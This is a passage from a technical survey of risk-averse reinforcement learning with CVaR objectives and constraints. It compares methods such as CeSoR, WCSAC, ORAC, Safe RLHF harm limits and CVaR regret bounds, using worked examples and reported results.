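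They also tested CeSoR at $\alpha=0.01$ in a driving game, where the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. That car brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods. It kept a longer distance from the car ahead and used the accelerator and brake less. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than risk-neutral training even on CVaR.

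The main limitation is that someone has to be able to control the conditions. This is easy in many simulators, and a company collecting driving data can choose its roads and hours, but in many environments nobody can control them.

### Learning from every episode

Luo and colleagues avoid this requirement by mixing two policies in each state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+(1-w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s).$$

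The risk-neutral policy $\pi^n$ learns from all stored episodes with an ordinary algorithm, while the CVaR gradient trains the adjustable policy $\pi'$ and the weight $w$. The idea is that caution often matters in only a few states. A driver on an empty motorway, for example, can just follow the road. In a maze with one noisy square, the cautious route differs from the risk-neutral one mainly at the start, and the trained agent used $\pi'$ mostly there. $\pi^n$ also reaches the goal early in training, which raises the worst returns so that they are no longer all equal.

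The mixture learned the safe detour at $\alpha=0.1$, where the plain CVaR gradient failed, but it had the advantage of a ready-made risk-neutral policy. In two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, the plain method stayed near the starting point while the mixture ran away from the region with noisy rewards. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study tasks that require caution nearly everywhere. Using a pre-trained deep network as the risk-neutral policy $\pi^n$ often led to a worse result than learning $\pi^n$ during training.

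Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the reward instead. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, $s-(s-R)^+$ equals the smaller of $R$ and $s$. If $s$ is already the VaR of the best policy, maximising CVaR therefore means maximising the mean of $\min(R,s)$. As *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* describes, the method spreads this capped return over the episode by giving the agent

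$$\min(k_t,s)-\min(k_{t-1},s)$$

at each step, where $k_t$ is the total reward so far. Without discounting, this is exactly the step-by-step reward that Muni and colleagues derived for dynamic programming. Successful episodes now count. With a cap of −16 in the guarded maze, for instance, a long-path success would score −16 and aimless wandering −32, so an ordinary policy gradient would reinforce the success. The difficulty is choosing the cap, because the right value depends on the policy that the agent has yet to find. If the cap is higher than any possible return, the agent is simply risk-neutral.

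*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* proposes a third approach, which needs no cap. CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels below $\alpha$, and unlike CVaR, VaR has a valid recursion over states and risk levels. The method therefore maximises

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)+\omega\,E_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\big].$$

Both terms have the same value, so the weight $\omega$ does not change the goal, but the agent estimates their gradients differently. For the second term, a network learns the quantiles of the remaining return in each state. The algorithm draws a level $\beta$ for each episode and updates it after every reward, according to how much return the agent still needs to reach its original quantile. It then reinforces actions that lead to better results than the network predicted at that level. Every step of every episode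 provides a learning signal, even when the ordinary CVaR gradient is zero. Nobody has proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start. However, $\omega$ can shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the standard CVaR gradient, with its usual guarantee.

The paper compares these methods using batches of only 20 episodes, so the plain gradient uses two to four episodes per update. Each method had ten runs per task.

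| Method | Maze | Lunar lander | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | fails | learns slowly | cautious but slow |
| Mixture | not tested | slightly better than plain | faster than plain |
| Return capping | high return, not always the safe path | high return, not consistently cautious | high return, enters the noisy region |
| Quantile gradients | safe path | high return, almost always lands on the safe side | high return, avoids the noisy region |

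In the lander task, the quantile method also reached the highest CVaR of all the methods at $\alpha=0.2$, and its CVaR in the pendulum task was high. Another 2024 method, which predicts whether an episode will end in the tail and reweights its rewards accordingly, failed in the maze and the lander task. Quantile gradients look like the best of these options when the designer cannot control the environment, but the evidence comes from three small tasks that the researchers modified themselves. The researchers did not test CeSoR, because it requires control of the environment.

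### How much mean return does caution cost?

These tasks make it easy to check whether an agent is cautious, but they show little about how much average return it must give up for a better tail, or whether the sacrifice is worthwhile. The lander gets a random bonus with a mean of zero on the right side of the landing area, so landing on the left doesn't lower its average return. The noise in the pendulum and running tasks also has a mean of zero. In the maze with the noisy square, the detour adds only a few steps.

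The clearest figures come from Greenberg and colleagues' third test, in which an agent decides how many servers to run for an hour. Its return is the negative of the combined cost of servers and waiting users. Demand surges in about one episode in 72, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The next table sets both costs of the risk-neutral agent to 100 and derives the others from the reported percentages.

| Training method | Servers normally in use | Mean cost | Average cost in worst 1% |
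|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Plain CVaR gradient | 8 | about 160 | about 67 |
| CeSoR | 5 | 107 | 56 |

CeSoR reduced the tail cost by 44% while increasing the mean cost by 7%. Its policy kept one spare server and added more when demand surged. The policy trained with the plain CVaR gradient kept eight servers running at all times, which increased the mean cost far more and reduced the tail cost less. A large loss of mean return is therefore not always necessary to reduce risk, and may instead mean that training has found a poor policy.

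### Tasks that never end

An energy storage system or a factory machine runs indefinitely, so it has no episodes over which to total the return. Researchers can instead apply CVaR to the reward or cost of a single step once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. The agent then doesn't have to keep a running total, as with the earlier constraint on the cost of a single step.

*Burning RED* (Rojas and Lee, 2024) uses this to learn the threshold and the policy together, without solving a separate problem for each possible threshold. Its algorithm updates both from the temporal-difference error, the gap between the agent's earlier prediction and its new one after seeing the next reward.

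In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead use three linked updates after every step. The first raises the threshold by $1-\alpha$ times a small step size if the latest cost exceeds it, and otherwise lowers it by $\alpha$ times the step size. These movements balance when a fraction $\alpha$ of costs exceed the threshold, which makes the threshold the VaR. The second update adjusts the estimated value of the latest action, and the third moves the policy slightly towards the actions that currently look best. The policy has to change slowly because every change alters the cost distribution, and therefore the correct threshold.

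Wang and colleagues report that their method came closer to the best CVaR than Rojas and Lee's in tests on machine replacement and energy storage, and changed its preferred actions less often. They guarantee only that the policy converges to a local optimum if it comes close enough to one late in training, while Rojas and Lee prove convergence to the optimal CVaR if the agent updates all state-action pairs in a balanced way. But Wang and colleagues do not need that balance, which is hard to maintain when the agent tries bad actions less and less often.

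Like that single-step constraint, long-run CVaR does not measure whether bad outcomes cluster in time. For a business that could survive isolated losses but not a month of them, the CVaR of a monthly total would be a better objective.

### Language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Each response is an episode and its score is the return, so the CVaR gradient applies directly. Chaudhary and colleagues took this approach in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024), training on the worst-scoring cases to make toxic output rarer.

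A low score can come from a difficult prompt or from an unlucky response, much as a bad result in the maze can come from the guard or from the agent's route. Suppose a tenth of prompts are so provocative that even the best responses to them score lower than any response to the other prompts. With $\alpha=0.1$ over the whole batch, training then only raises the mean score on those prompts, and rare bad responses to ordinary prompts have no effect. Applying CVaR separately to several responses for each prompt would address those rare failures instead. The choice depends on whether the developer is more worried about hostile users or about occasional failures with ordinary ones.

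Using only the tail also makes errors in the human feedback more damaging. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* studies an agent that never sees its reward. After each of $K$ episodes, it learns only whether a person prefers that episode to a fixed reference, and an adversary may reverse up to $F$ of these answers. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the total CVaR lost relative to the best policy grows no faster than

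$$d\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{dF}{\alpha},$$

apart from logarithms, smaller terms and a factor for how strongly preferences respond to reward. Moving from $\alpha=1$ to $\alpha=0.01$ multiplies the first term, which covers ordinary statistical error, by 10, and the term for reversed answers by 100. This is because CVaR can give a single episode in the tail up to $1/\alpha$ times its normal weight, although the weights still average to 1.

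The proposed algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve unfamiliar combinations of features, because one false answer there could shift the reward estimate most. The researchers tested it on a two-step problem with nine options at $\alpha=0.2$, with 20 reversed answers in 6,000 episodes. Under four kinds of attack, the total loss was between 2,603 and 2,700, about half that of a version without the weights. A simpler algorithm that assumed all answers were honest sometimes lost even less, because it allowed for less uncertainty about the reward and so explored less. But with 80 reversed answers, its confidence range excluded the true reward in every trial. The test did not involve a language model, and the algorithm relied on exact planning, which is not feasible at the scale of a language model.

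## What do deep safe-learning algorithms actually bound?

Several algorithms train neural networks to keep the CVaR of cost within a budget, but they apply CVaR to different quantities, even though their papers describe the constraint in nearly the same words. An agent can meet the limit on one quantity while breaking the limit on another.

### Four quantities with the same name

- **Whole-episode cost** is the total from the start of an episode to its end. The CVaR constraint in the earlier sections uses this quantity.
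- **Cost-to-go** is the discounted cost from the current state and action onwards. Past cost does not count, and the limit is supposed to hold in every state.
- **Single-step cost** is the cost of one step drawn at random from all the steps the agent takes, as in the method of Lee and colleagues.
- **Return** is the total reward. Its CVaR has to stay above a floor, as a stand-in for safety.

Suppose four robots run episodes of 100 steps, with no discounting. Each violation has a cost of 1, and a delivery gives a return of 10. With $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR must be at most 25 for whole-episode cost and for cost-to-go, at most 0.25 for single-step cost, and at least 5 for return. The table gives the CVaR of each quantity, with broken limits in bold.

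| Robot's behaviour | Whole episode | Highest cost-to-go | Single step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 violations in every episode | 5 | 5 | **0.5** | 10 |
| 60 violations in a row in 1% of episodes | 6 | **60** | 0.06 | 10 |
| 60 violations in a row in 10% of episodes | **60** | **60** | **0.6** | 10 |
| No violations, but no delivery in 10% of episodes | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The third robot does the most harm, but it would meet the floor on return because it always delivers. The second robot is acceptable over the whole episode because its disasters are rare, but once a disaster begins, the remaining cost is far above 25.

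If the designer divides the episode budget by the number of steps, as here, the single-step limit is never looser than the whole-episode limit. The worst tenth of episodes contains a tenth of all steps, so the worst tenth of steps must be at least as bad on average. A limit on cost-to-go in every state also covers the start of the episode, so it is usually stricter too. But in practice, algorithms enforce this limit only on average across states, which can make it much weaker.

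### WCSAC and the tail of cost-to-go

The usual baseline in later papers is Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, or WCSAC, from Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer, reuses them for training, and gives the agent a bonus for varied actions. The policy is the "actor", and the networks that predict future reward and cost are the "critics". WCSAC works as follows:

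1. The agent acts and stores the state, action, reward and cost of each step.
2. Two networks learn the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost-to-go for each state and action.
3. The algorithm assumes that cost-to-go has a normal distribution, so its CVaR is $\mu+k\sigma$, where $k$ is about 1.75 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.80 for $\alpha=0.5$.
4. The policy shifts towards actions with a high predicted return minus $\lambda$ times this CVaR.
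5. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises if the average CVaR over a batch of stored states is above the budget, and falls if it is below.

The paper defines a policy as safe if the CVaR of cost-to-go is within the budget at every time step, but the multiplier in the last step of the algorithm responds only to an average. In a longer follow-up, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the constraint should apply to starting states instead of stored ones. They argue that using stored states is valid if discounting is strong or episodes are very long, and that it also works well in practice otherwise.

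Averaging the CVaR over starting states would still not give the CVaR of whole-episode cost. Suppose the robot starts a tenth of its episodes in a crowded room, where it always causes a cost of 100, and the rest in an empty room, where it causes none. The room determines the cost, so the CVaR is 100 in the crowded room and 0 in the empty one. The average of these is 10, the mean cost, but the CVaR over all episodes at $\alpha=0.1$ is 100. This matters for navigation tasks that place hazards at random in each episode, because the agent can see some of the danger from the start.

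Assuming that cost is normally distributed also introduces error. In the earlier example with a cost of 100 in a tenth of episodes and 0 otherwise, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The formula gives a CVaR of about 63 at $\alpha=0.1$, where the true value is 100, and about 34 at $\alpha=0.5$, where the true value is 20.

Yang and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. In the simpler one, a robot drives to a goal near a single hazard and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside it. The budget is 15. The baselines were SAC and two methods that limit the mean cost, SAC-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO). The next table gives the results of 300 test episodes per method, 100 for each of three training runs.

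| Method | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR of cost, $\alpha=0.5$ | CVaR of cost, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, trained at $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, trained at $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, trained at $\alpha=0.1$ | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

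SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on mean cost, but its worst tenth of episodes was far worse than that of an agent without any constraint. Nearly all of its cost came from those episodes. Only WCSAC trained at $\alpha=0.1$ kept the CVaR of the worst tenth below 15, though this CVaR was estimated from just 30 episodes. At $\alpha=0.5$, WCSAC used less than a quarter of its budget. This may be because its normal approximation can overstate the CVaR when the tail fraction is large.

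The 2022 paper replaces the normal distribution with a network that predicts any chosen quantile of the cost-to-go. It estimates CVaR by averaging predictions at random levels within the top $\alpha$. Yang and colleagues compared the two versions on a toy problem in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. In one variant, the spy has to retire after five missions if the average reward is too low, so total costs cluster around two values. With a budget of 15 and $\alpha=0.1$, the normal version exceeded the budget over 10,000 test episodes, while the quantile version stayed within it. The normal version was reliable only for $\alpha$ of 0.7 or more. The quantile version was safe at every $\alpha$ but left more of the budget unused when $\alpha$ was small.

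### What an agent loses by ignoring past cost

Cost-to-go excludes the cost already incurred, and WCSAC's policy does not observe that cost either. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, measured how much this lowers return in a ten-step problem with a budget of 15. At $\alpha=0.5$, the best policy without this information has a mean return of 12.07, compared with 14.40 for a policy that can adapt to past cost. The gap is wider at $\alpha=0.1$, where the mean returns are 9.40 and 13.93.

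The RAC algorithm gives the policy the rank of the cost so far among the costs it usually incurs by that point. It also turns the limit on the whole episode into limits for single states. Suppose past cost exceeds some level $a$ in 5% of episodes, and future cost exceeds some level $b$ in 5% of episodes. The total can then exceed $a+b$ in at most 10% of episodes, however the two are related. If $a$ is 10 and the total should stay within 15, the agent can try to keep $b$ at 5. The agent gets a target like this in each state, but the target may be stricter than necessary, because the total may exceed 15 in far fewer than 10% of episodes.

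### Why multipliers oscillate and agents stop moving

A Lagrange multiplier accumulates past violations. If the CVaR of cost starts at 100 and the budget is 25, the multiplier keeps rising until the CVaR reaches 25, so the penalty is highest when the agent first meets the budget. The agent then becomes more cautious than necessary, and the multiplier falls until violations return. Some algorithms reduce these swings with PID control, which also responds to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing.

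Errors in the cost critic make the swings worse. According to *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022), inaccurate cost estimates made the multiplier unstable in earlier algorithms that reuse stored data. Estimating the tail adds noise, since the worst tenth of 20 recent episodes is only two episodes. Even with perfect estimates, a duality gap can make the agent switch between a policy that is too risky and one that is too safe. Lee and colleagues had to tune the step sizes for the multiplier and the threshold, and trained for 5 to 18 million steps. In their running tasks, the multiplier and threshold then oscillated around steady levels, and the threshold matched the upper quantile of the robot's speed.

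An agent can also learn to do nothing. Early in training it causes many violations, so the multiplier rises quickly, and standing still is an easy way to avoid cost. The multiplier then falls, but the agent has stopped collecting data about other behaviour. If its critic overestimates the cost of a safe route, no new experience corrects the error.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a version of Greenberg and colleagues' guarded maze with a separate cost signal. The short path costs 2, or 20 if the guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. With a budget of 5 and $\alpha=0.05$, only the long path is acceptable. WCSAC sometimes took neither path, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimating the cost of the long one. The cause was different in the original maze, where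 the plain CVaR gradient got stuck because it learned nothing from successful episodes.

Their algorithm, ORAC, separates two kinds of uncertainty. The guard's appearance is random, and more experience would not change that. The agent's uncertainty about an unfamiliar route, however, shrinks with experience. ORAC measures this second kind by training several critics on the same data and checking how much they disagree. At each training step, it changes WCSAC in the following way:

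1. It raises the predicted return, and lowers the predicted cost quantiles, by a multiple of the critics' disagreement.
2. It averages the lowered quantiles over the worst $\alpha$, so the agent remains averse to the environment's own randomness.
3. It reduces the weight on cost if this optimistic CVaR is below the budget, and increases it if the CVaR is above.
4. It shifts the agent's action a limited distance towards a better combination of optimistic return and cost.

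These shifts affect only which experience the agent collects, and they shrink to zero during training. The final policy has the same constraint as in WCSAC. In the maze, the share of each method's ten training runs that learned the long path was as follows.

| Chance of a guard | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 80% |

The researchers had to add a small reward in one corner to encourage exploration of the long path, so the agents did not rely on optimism alone.

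The benefit was less clear in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, which had a budget of 10 and episodes of 400 steps. The next table gives the mean reward and the CVaR of cost at the tail fraction used in training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | $\alpha$ | WCSAC reward | ORAC reward | WCSAC tail cost | ORAC tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0.5 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Reach a goal | 0.25 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
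| Press a button | 0.5 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Press a button | 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

ORAC stayed within the budget in three of the four cases and WCSAC in one, but every difference between the two is smaller than the variation between training runs. SAC-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward than either, but its mean costs in the two tasks were 15.5 and 19.7, so it failed to meet even a limit on mean cost.

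The third test was CityLearn, a simulation of heating and power use in buildings with occasional power cuts. With a budget of 720 for a month and $\alpha=0.05$, the two risk-averse methods, ORAC and WCSAC, both had a tail cost of about 700. ORAC's mean reward was −1,299, compared with −1,418 for WCSAC. SAC-Lagrangian's was −606, but its tail cost was 861, which exceeded the budget. ORAC therefore gave up somewhat less reward than WCSAC to stay within the budget, but the loss was still large. McCarthy and colleagues also point out that ORAC does not guarantee safety during training.

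### Checking the cost of whole episodes

If WCSAC's critic underestimates the tail, the multiplier stays too low and nothing corrects it. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) instead update the multiplier from the actual costs of recent episodes. After each episode, the algorithm adds the total cost to a list, averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the list, and compares that average with the budget. The multiplier therefore responds to the whole-episode CVaR.

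The policy update still uses a critic that predicts the CVaR of cost-to-go in each state. The multiplier, which sets how strongly the agent avoids cost, therefore responds to a different quantity from the one the critic uses to judge which actions are costly. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of $\delta$, its CVaR is wrong by at most $\delta/\sqrt\alpha$, or about $3.2\,\delta$ at $\alpha=0.1$. The "Langevin" part of the algorithm adds random noise to the training of several reward critics, which keeps them diverse and makes them less likely to settle on poor estimates.

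They tested the algorithm on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25, five training runs and 30 test episodes per run. The baselines were WCSAC and four methods that limit the mean cost, two of them with PID control. The new algorithm's mean cost was below 25 in every task and was the lowest of all the methods in seven, including one tie. In four running tasks, it also earned the highest reward of the methods within the budget. In a task where a robot had to reach a goal, WCSAC's mean cost was 3.2, compared with 16.9 for the new algorithm, but WCSAC earned half as much reward.

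The main results give only the mean cost, so we cannot tell from them whether the tail budget held. In one circling task, the mean cost was 19.2, but it varied so much between training runs that at least one run must have averaged more than 25. In a driving simulator with a budget of 0.1, no method kept even its mean cost within the budget.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* also states its constraint for whole episodes. Its method, VIA, includes past cost in the agent's state and adjusts the threshold $s$ towards the VaR after each batch of episodes. However, the multiplier then compares the budget with

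$$s+E[C]\quad\text{instead of}\quad s+\frac1\alpha E\big[(C-s)^+\big].$$

The first expression is VaR plus the mean cost, which can be much lower or much higher than the CVaR. If the cost is 100 in 9% of episodes and 0 otherwise, the VaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 0 and the mean is 9, so the expression equals 9, but the CVaR is 90. If the cost is 20 in every episode, the expression equals 40 and the CVaR is 20. The researchers chose the mean because the critic learns from old data and may be unreliable. Averaging the costs of the worst recent episodes, as Keswani and colleagues' algorithm does, would have avoided the critic without changing the constraint.

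The experiment simulated a robot in an arena with eight obstacles, using $\alpha=0.1$ and a budget of 10. The robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step within half a metre of an obstacle, and a collision ends the episode. The next table shows the constrained methods.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 |
| RCPO (limits mean cost) | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 |
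| WCSAC | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO (quantile critic) | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 |

VIA performed best at the task, but the tail budget probably contributed little to that result. All the mean costs are far below 10, and the results do not include the CVaR. Cost also stops accumulating after a collision, so a robot that always crashed within ten steps of approaching an obstacle would stay within the budget. Two unconstrained baselines reached the goal in 77% and 78% of episodes.

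After training, a program tests how the policy reacts to small errors in its observations. For each state along a route, it computes guaranteed bounds on the robot's possible actions if every sensor reading is slightly wrong. It then simulates nine actions within those bounds for one control interval and checks for collisions. VIA passed in 99.1% of states and RCPO in 97.4%, although RCPO had the lower mean cost. The guarantee covers only the range of actions, because nine samples cannot rule out every collision. On a physical robot, VIA passed in 99.2% of states, but 8% of 500 trials still ended in a collision. The check usefully tests sensitivity to sensor noise, but it does not measure the tail of episode cost.

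The lack of reported tails is one reason for Tetteh and Fleming's independent evaluation in 2026.

### Trust regions and constraints on return

Trust-region methods offer an alternative to multipliers for enforcing a tail budget. They limit how far each update can move the policy, so that estimates from the current policy's episodes remain accurate for the next policy. Kim and Oh's TRC (2022) uses this to bound the CVaR of an episode's discounted cost from the start. According to *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, TRC derives an upper bound on CVaR that the agent can optimise with gradients. It had almost no violations but needed fresh episodes for every update, which slows training.

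*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) extended the approach to robots that must meet several constraints at once, such as avoiding collisions, saving energy and keeping their balance. They report that their algorithm needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the baselines to satisfy all the constraints in tasks with several, and had 1.78 times fewer violations in tasks with one. McCarthy and colleagues describe a trust-region method by Kim and colleagues that constrains the mean and standard deviation of cost, but do not regard this as a limit on tail risk. Such a limit matches a CVaR limit if costs are normally distributed. Otherwise, it has the same errors as the first version of WCSAC.

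*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses a CVaR constraint without a cost signal. Its algorithm, CPPO, maximises mean return while keeping the CVaR of return above a floor. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that keeps policy updates small. In each round, the agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy and adjusts the policy, the threshold and the multiplier together. It then resets the floor based on the returns from that batch, so the designer does not set a fixed standard of safety.

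CPPO is meant to protect performance when the environment or the agent's observations differ from those in training. Ying and colleagues prove that the possible loss of return grows with the gap between the values of the best and worst states. Raising the lower tail of return is an indirect way to narrow this gap without planning for the single worst state. They report that CPPO achieved higher reward on simulated robots in MuJoCo than other PPO-like algorithms and earlier CVaR methods, and was more robust when they disturbed the robots' dynamics or observations. These results are evidence of reliable performance, but CPPO prevents harm to others only if the reward accounts for that harm.

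### Harm limits for language models

Developers who fine-tune language models under a safety constraint usually limit the average harm score. In Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023), one model scores how helpful a response is, another scores how harmful it is, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps the mean harm score below a limit. Harmless responses can have negative scores, so they can offset dangerous ones. If 99% of responses score −1 and 1% score 50, the mean is about −0.5, which meets a limit of 0, but the CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$ is 50. The risk-averse fine-tuning method of Chaudhary and colleagues optimises for the worst-scoring cases but sets no limit on harm.

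A developer setting a tail budget for a language model would also have to choose which tail to bound. If the harm model scores each complete response once, the response is both a single step and a whole episode, so the main choice is whether to apply CVaR to all responses together or separately for each prompt. As with the crowded room, the average of the per-prompt CVaRs can be low even if some prompts always lead to harmful responses. For an agent that takes hundreds of actions to complete a task, harm can accumulate, so the developer also has to choose whether to limit the harm of each action, the harm still to come or the harm of the whole task.

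## How much data does it take to learn and verify a tail?

Few episodes fall in the tail of any cost or return. A test of 100 episodes has ten tail episodes at $\alpha=0.1$ and one at $\alpha=0.01$. If a disaster happens in one episode out of 1,000, about 90% of such tests will not include it, because $0.999^{100}\approx0.905$. A developer needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Having few tail episodes also slows CVaR policy-gradient training, which learns only from the tail.

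### How accurate is an estimated CVaR?

The usual estimate is the average of the worst $\alpha N$ of $N$ independent episodes. If $N$ is large and the cost distribution has a unique quantile, the variance of this estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[(C-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^+\big]}{\alpha^2N}.$$

This follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, whose value hardly changes when the threshold is slightly off its best value, the VaR. A small error in the estimated VaR therefore has little effect, and the CVaR estimate behaves like an ordinary average of $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+(C-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^+/\alpha$ over the episodes.

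The $\alpha^2$ seems to imply that a tail one tenth the size needs a hundred times as many episodes. But the variance of the excess shrinks too, because fewer episodes have any excess. If costs in the tail exceed VaR by $m$ on average, with variance $v$, the expression becomes

$$\frac{v+(1-\alpha)m^2}{\alpha N},$$

so the accuracy depends on the number of tail episodes, $\alpha N$. For example, suppose costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. Costs above any threshold then exceed it by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the excess is 19 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.99 at $\alpha=0.01$, which gives the following standard errors.

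| Quantity | True value | Standard error, 100 episodes | Episodes for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | 33 | 4.4 | 1,900 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.01$ | 56 | 14.1 | 19,900 |

The 14.1 is only a rough guide, because the estimate at $\alpha=0.01$ is the highest of the 100 costs. The ten-episode tail estimates in Tetteh and Fleming's benchmark need similar caution.

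The estimate is also too low on average, because the formula uses the threshold that gives the lowest value on the sample. Small tests therefore make policies look safer than they are. In the earlier example, where the cost is 100 in a tenth of episodes and 0 otherwise, the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 100, but an estimate from 100 episodes averages about 88 and can never be above 100.

### Learning to maximise the CVaR of return

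Learning theorists measure how quickly an agent learns by its regret. For a CVaR objective, this is the total shortfall of the agent's policies over $K$ episodes:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}^*_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R(\pi_k))\big],$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}^*_\alpha$ is the best achievable value and $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$. If regret grows like $\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$.

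In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bastani, Shen and colleagues proved the first such bound for static CVaR. Their agent plans with an optimistic model, in which unfamiliar actions may lead to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. It therefore tries these actions until it has enough data to rule out the imaginary reward.

In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) improved the bound and proved a limit that no algorithm can beat. The proof of the limit uses options that pay either 0 or 1. An option that pays 0 with probability $\alpha$ has a CVaR of 0, while one that pays 0 with probability $\alpha-\varepsilon$ has a CVaR of $\varepsilon/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.01$, failure rates of 1% and 0.9% give CVaRs of 0 and 0.1, and telling them apart takes on the order of $\alpha/\varepsilon^2=10{,}000$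 trials. At $\alpha=0.1$, failure rates of 10% and 9% give the same two CVaRs, and telling them apart takes about 1,000 trials.

Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, estimates the transition probabilities and works backwards through the augmented state. It subtracts a bonus from the expected shortfall of rarely tried actions, then runs the policy and threshold with the highest optimistic CVaR. The agent needn't explore different values of the running total, because the reward distributions are assumed to be known in advance. However, the proof that the algorithm matches the lower limit requires returns to have a continuous distribution whose density stays above a positive minimum. Wang and colleagues left open whether this condition is necessary.

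*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) shows that the unchanged algorithm achieves near-minimax regret to leading order even when returns are discrete. The original proof required the chosen threshold to be close to the true quantile, which may be impossible to identify when returns are discrete. Chen's proof doesn't use the quantile. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0 always gives an estimated CVaR of 0. The algorithm's chosen threshold must give an estimate at least as high, so the estimated mean shortfall below that threshold is at most $\alpha$. A shortfall between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so the variance is also at most $\alpha$, apart from estimation error.

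The next table shows the main term of each bound, leaving out constants and logarithms. There are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, and returns lie between 0 and 1.

| Result | Condition on returns | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | none of continuity | $\sqrt{S^3AHK}/\alpha$ |
| Wang and colleagues | none of continuity | $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$ |
| Wang and colleagues | continuous, density bounded below | $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ |
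| Chen | none of continuity | $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | worst case | $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ |

With the last rate, cutting $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 requires ten times as many episodes for the same average loss, whereas a factor of $1/\alpha$ would require a hundred times as many.

These rates apply only after a very large number of episodes. Chen's full bound has other terms that still contain $1/\alpha$, and the main term dominates only when $K$ is above roughly $S^2A^2H^4/\alpha^2$. For a grid with 20 cells, four moves and 20 steps at $\alpha=0.1$, that is about 100 billion episodes. The bounds are therefore useful for understanding how the difficulty grows as the tail shrinks, but are little help in planning an experiment.

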